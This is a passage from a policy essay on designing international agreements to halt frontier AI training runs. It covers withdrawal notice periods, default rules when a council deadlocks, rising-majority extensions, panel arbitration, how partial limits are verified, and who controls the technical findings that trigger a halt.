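North Korea found a way to shorten its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it that June, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said that only one day remained. Many states still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement should therefore state that a suspended notice lapses, so that a state that later decides to withdraw has to give full notice again.

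Finke recommends a notice period of four months for an agreement that caps the size of training runs. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so if a member gave notice when an outsider began building one, the member could be free to train by the time it was finished.

Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if an outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. In setting the notice period at four months, he also assumes that members can't monitor or prevent an outsider's purchase of chips, and that construction doesn't get faster. If builders could finish a data centre in two months, the same reasoning would give a notice period of two months. A low limit on training would also shorten the notice period, because smaller data centres take less time to build.

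### Halts that last longer than the notice period

A default halt may last for years if the state accepts it, but a state that rejects it can give notice on the first day and resume training after four months. The 120 days of testing, debate and voting described earlier take almost as long, so the developer's state could give notice when the case opened and be free to train at about the time the council ruled.

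Finke's clause would allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events". Treaties with this wording usually let the departing state judge for itself whether such events have happened. Drafters could specify that a halt finding does not count as an extraordinary event, but a government that wanted to leave could probably cite something else, such as a rival's progress.

The notice period also affects bargaining before anyone leaves. In the earlier example, the leading state gets 6 units without an agreement and the lagging state gets 2. Under a narrow halt-by-default, which stops only the run that reached the trigger, the leading state settles for 4 and the lagging state gets 6. Suppose that the figures without an agreement reflect a seven-month lead, that each state would get 4 if there were no lead, and that the lead shrinks by a day for each day of the halt. This example ignores other gains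 and losses during the notice period.

With four months' notice, the leading state still has a three-month lead when it leaves, so leaving is worth about 4.9 to it. It would refuse any settlement below that, so the lagging state would have to accept 5.1 instead of 6. With one month's notice, leaving is worth 5.7, nearly as much as having no agreement. With seven months' notice, the lead is gone before the state can leave, so the settlement stays at 4 and 6. A longer notice period makes the halt more binding, but it also gives a leading state more reason not to sign.

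Some treaties restrict withdrawal when a state would most want to leave. Under the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, a state at war can't leave until the war ends. An AI agreement could similarly bar withdrawal during a halt. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear treaty, which suggests that the governments with the most to lose avoid such clauses.

Leaving out the withdrawal clause would have a similar effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty without one unless all the members agree or the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members would probably qualify. But a legal ban on leaving, like the return of the Iran sanctions, would not force a powerful state to comply.

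Licensed chips would put more pressure on a state that left, because the other key holders could refuse to sign its next licence. Its chips would then stop within days or weeks, and it would need time to make or buy replacements. A government that expected to leave would stockpile unlicensed chips first, so inspectors would have to look for hidden chips from the day the agreement began.

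## What rules lie between halting and continuing?

A state that would defy an open-ended halt, or leave the agreement because of it, might tolerate a halt that ends after a month. Drafters can also make a halt harder to renew as it goes on, base the default on the experts' report, send deadlocks to a panel, or stop only the riskiest part of a developer's work.

### Halts that expire or need more votes over time

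Under a short automatic halt, training stops when the technical body reports that a model has reached the trigger. It resumes on a set date unless the council votes to renew the halt. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have given the US government a similar power over individual models. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) describes a provisional order that would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

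An AI council should probably copy the requirement for a fresh finding, since its members could otherwise keep renewing a halt on one old report. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the wait preparing to train faster, and that an expiry date gives everyone with an interest in the renewal a chance to lobby governments. He nevertheless recommends a much longer time limit, five years, for an agreement capping training runs. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members couldn't accept the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

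A halt could also need more votes the longer it lasts. South Africa has this rule for states of emergency, as its Constitutional Court explained in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026). An emergency ends after 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it. Every later extension needs 60%, and no extension can exceed three months. On a council of seven, a halt might need four votes at first, five after three months and six after a year. These thresholds roughly follow the break-even rule, under which a longer halt needs stronger evidence of danger.

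The defaults for starting and lifting a halt can also differ, as they do for the stages of a test ban inspection. A halt might need a vote to start and then stay in force until another vote lifts it, as the UN sanctions on Iraq did.

### Following the experts or asking a panel

The default could depend on the technical body's report. If the body finds that the model has reached the trigger, a deadlock stops training, and if it finds that the model hasn't, training continues.

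Suppose the probability of danger is 20%, a missed danger does 100 units of harm, a false alarm does 1 unit a month, and the deadlock lasts two years. Always halting has an expected loss of 19.2 units (80% of 24), and always continuing has an expected loss of 20. If the report is right 70% of the time and the default follows it, the expected loss falls to 11.8, with 6 units from missed dangers and the rest from false alarms.

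The agreement would also need a default for when a report is inconclusive or missing. If training continued whenever there was no report, the developer's state would gain by withholding the model. Drafters could reserve a full halt for the worst findings. The sponsors of the planned SAFE AI Act want a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

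Another option is to send the deadlock to a small panel. Each side might name one member, and those two would choose a third. If they couldn't agree, somebody else would need the power to fill the seat. At the WTO, when two governments can't agree on the members of a trade panel within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to appoint them. Because of this rule, the United States could not keep the panels empty, even though it could disable the appeals court.

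Finke considers a standing council of experts but says governments might resist it because the experts might weigh risks differently, for instance by caring more about rogue AI than about unemployment, or be more or less cautious overall. He suggests asking the experts narrower questions, such as whether testers can make a model produce harmful answers despite its safeguards. But the result can depend on who the testers are. In one trial that Finke describes, no tester got past the safeguards on all ten test cases in about 3,000 combined hours. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

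A rule could instead require the panel to choose one side's final offer, with no power to compromise. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since 1974. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate.

The two states' ideal limits are 3 and 7, on the scale from 0 (full halt) to 10 (no limit). Suppose the panel picks whichever offer is closer to its own view, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6. The states' best offers are then 4 and 6, and the average outcome is 5. If the stricter state asked for 3 instead, it would win only a quarter of the time, and the average would rise to 5.25. But if the panel's view could be anywhere from 0 to 10, each state would do best to ask for its ideal limit. Final offers therefore bring the states closer together only when the states can roughly predict the panel's view. The states also need a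 term they can adjust, such as the size of a run or the length of a halt.

### Stopping only part of the work

The default rule in a deadlock could bar the developer from starting larger runs or releasing the model, while letting testers keep studying a saved copy. Drafters could also borrow a training limit from Scher and colleagues, whose draft caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one.

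A partial default could also cover models already in use. The House "kill switch" bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). A council could then order a developer to throttle a model without shutting it down. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the power to stop or discourage the release of models with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

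The right partial limit depends on the danger. A ban on release would keep a model that can help make biological weapons away from the public, though someone could still steal it. The ban would do much less to reduce the danger from a model that can carry out AI research, because the developer could still use it in-house.

### How the designs compare

The table assumes a council of several states, except where it mentions a council of two.

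| Design | Cost of errors | Who gains from stalling | Effect on power | Willingness to sign | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short automatic halt | Low for false alarms, high if danger takes longer to prove | The developer's state, until the halt expires | A short halt costs the leader little of its lead | High | Good, since a short halt is hardly worth defying |
| Default follows the report | Low if the report is accurate | Whoever expects an unwelcome report | Moves to the technical body | Depends on trust in the experts | Fair |
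| Partial limit | Moderate either way | Neither side gains much | Moves to whoever drafts the limit | High | Poor, because it is hard to verify |
| Rising majority | Low for a single dangerous run, higher if danger keeps growing | The developer's state, as the threshold rises | Moves towards the developer's state over time | High, but no effect on a council of two | Improves as the halt lengthens |
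| Panel or final offers | Depends on the panel | Either side, until the panel has its members | Moves to the deciding panellist | Low for great powers | Poor against a great power that loses |
| Vote to start, vote to lift | High, both for missed dangers and for long false alarms | The developer's state before the halt, a rival during it | Stays with states that can block a vote | High | Good at first, worse later |

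If the majority needed to continue a halt rises over time, the halt becomes easier to enforce as it lengthens, because more governments must support it. After a year, six of the seven members would have to support it, so at most one would be resisting. The rule is less suitable for a danger that grows every month, because the break-even probability then barely rises with time. It changes nothing on a council of two, where a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require the support of both states.

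A partial limit may be the hardest default to replace. In the earlier model, the states at 3 and 7 could not agree to move a default of 5, so neither would gain much by stalling. The drafters' number might therefore last for years, so they should choose it carefully even though it is meant as a fallback.

States may readily sign an agreement that requires one vote to start a halt and another to lift it, because any state with a veto can block a halt at the first vote. For the same reason, the council might never start one. If it did, every veto holder would support the halt at first, and enforcement would get harder only if one of them changed its mind.

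The panel scores poorly on enforcement for a different reason. It leaves the decision to a few people whom a losing government can't outvote, so the government can't hope to win the next round as it could after losing a vote. The United States objected to the WTO's appeals court partly for this reason, even though only tariffs and subsidies were at stake.

### One procedure from day 0

Suppose a council of seven combines a short automatic halt with a rule that requires a larger majority to extend it for longer. The technical body's finding stops a training run for 30 days. A simple majority (four votes) can extend the halt to day 90. After that, two thirds (five votes) can renew it for up to 90 days at a time.

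When the finding arrives, the training run has 60 days left. The trial to test whether non-experts could use the model to make a biological weapon takes 70 days. The developer's state and two allies want training to resume. The other four members are worried, and two of them, a rival state and its ally, also want the developer to lose time.

| Day | The danger is real | It is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
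| 0 | The technical body reports a trigger and the run stops | The same |
| 5 | Testers receive the model and begin the trial | The same |
| 28 | The council votes 4–3 to extend the halt to day 90 | The same |
| 75 | The trial shows that the model helps non-experts | The trial shows that the model makes no difference |
| 85 | One of the developer's allies changes sides, and the council renews the halt by 5–2 | Only the rival and its ally vote to renew |
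| 90 | The halt continues, for up to 90 more days | Training resumes, and the run ends on day 150 |

If the danger is real, the developer's state would act first on day 5. If it held back the model until day 25, the trial would end on day 95, so the council would vote on day 85 without the results. The vote might then stay at 4–3, and training would resume on day 90. But the results would arrive five days later, and the technical body could use them to make a new finding with 55 days of training left. The developer's state would have to hold back the model until day 80 to finish the run before the results came.

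The vote on day 28 is a better opportunity for obstruction. If one worried member stays away, perhaps in return for a trade concession, the halt lapses on day 30 and the run ends on day 90. The trial would still finish on day 75. But if the developer's state had also handed over the model 15 days late, the results would not come until the day the run ended, and the procedure would fail. Drafters could remove the gain from withholding access by extending the halt, without a vote, by one day for each day the testers wait.

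In the false alarm, the rival would try to keep the trial from reporting before day 85, for example by asking for more participants. Even if this kept all four worried members in favour of the halt, they would be one vote short of renewing it. The rival and its ally would need three more states to keep the run stopped indefinitely here, compared with one under a plain halt-by-default, in which resuming takes five votes.

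The false alarm still delays the developer by 90 days. If its rival kept training, the developer would lose about 42% of a seven-month lead, compared with about 14% if the halt ended on day 30. The council could shorten the delay by letting four members lift the halt as soon as the results arrived.

The same procedure would be much weaker on a council of two. Either state could let the halt lapse on day 30, so the developer's state could finish the run by handing over the model 15 days late. A better automatic period for two states would be at least as long as the slowest decisive test, here 75 days after the finding. The leading state would find that harder to accept than 30 days.

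### A chain of short halts

Temporary powers often outlast the emergency that justified them. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an article in the Yale Law Journal, pointed out that the United States had been under at least one state of emergency for forty years. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but a notice is enough to do so. Congress can end one early only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

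In an AI council, a rival that lost the vote on day 85 could press for a second finding about a different ability, such as cyberattacks. That finding would stop the run for another 30 days, and a third could follow.

A government can also avoid a voting rule by using a different law. South Africa's rising majority never applied to its Covid-19 restrictions because the government used a disaster law instead of declaring a state of emergency. Under that law, a declaration lasts three months, and a minister can extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The disaster the minister declared in March 2020 lasted until April 2022. An opposition party argued that the law allowed a state of emergency without the safeguards. The government replied that a disaster declaration, unlike a state of emergency, doesn't let ministers override the bill of rights. The Constitutional Court of South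 Africa dismissed the challenge in February 2026.

A rising majority for AI halts would have the same gap if the technical body could avoid the higher thresholds by repeatedly tightening the limits on training. Drafters could close the gap by counting all halts and emergency limits on the same model towards one total. A second finding on day 90 would then immediately need five votes. They might permit one more 30-day halt for a danger nobody had tested for, if the evidence concerned a different ability and the testers could not have found it earlier.

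A hard limit would be stricter. Under the test ban treaty published by CTBTO, an inspection can last 60 days and be extended by at most 70, however many members want longer. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries to deal with crises, each for at most six months with no renewal. That limit held until 82 BC, when Sulla took the office with no fixed term. But a halt that ends on a fixed date may release a model that is still unsafe, whereas an inspection can end without making the world more dangerous. Cumulative counting is probably the better remedy because it lets a large majority extend the halt.

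### Checking a partial limit

A full halt is fairly easy to check because the chips should be idle. Under a partial limit, the chips may be running permitted tests, which inspectors have to distinguish from training. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to do this.

At full speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do 10²³ operations in about 17 minutes. A developer allowed to use a large data centre for safety tests could also hide that much training in an afternoon.

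Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they leave less room for rival interpretations. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But that limit was hard to check, because each government had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better measurements.

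The best safeguard is to keep the permitted work physically separate. Testers could use a small group of chips in another building while the main data centre stayed off. Sixteen H100s would need about ten weeks to do 10²³ operations, so inspectors would have time to notice. The technical body could use its own machines for tests that need far more computing power, especially those that run many copies of a model for days. A ban on release needs much less inspection, since a public release is hard to hide.

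### Who controls the first finding?

In the procedure above, one report stops a run for 30 days before anybody votes. Whoever influences that report can halt a competitor, or protect a favoured developer by preventing one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about an OpenAI proposal for regulating frontier AI, under which evaluators could not block a model's release. The rest of that regime would depend on how officials defined the thresholds and who carried out the assessments, and most of what the regime needed did not yet exist.

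The MIRI draft gives the Director-General a four-year term that the council can renew once. Renewal needs consensus, so either the United States or China could block it, and a Director-General who wanted a second term would have a reason not to offend either. A single longer term would remove that reason. The test ban treaty also bars its staff from taking instructions from any government. A state that abuses its right to request inspections under that treaty can temporarily lose that right or its eligibility for the treaty's council. An AI agreement could impose similar penalties on a member that pressed for a halt without evidence.

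Drafters could also require two of three independent teams to agree on a finding. If each team is right 70% of the time, the joint finding is wrong 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single team. If a rival controlled one team and had it always report danger, a safe model would face a halt 51% of the time, compared with every time if that team decided alone. This is still a serious weakness, but a false finding could stop the run for only 30 days unless four governments voted to extend the halt.
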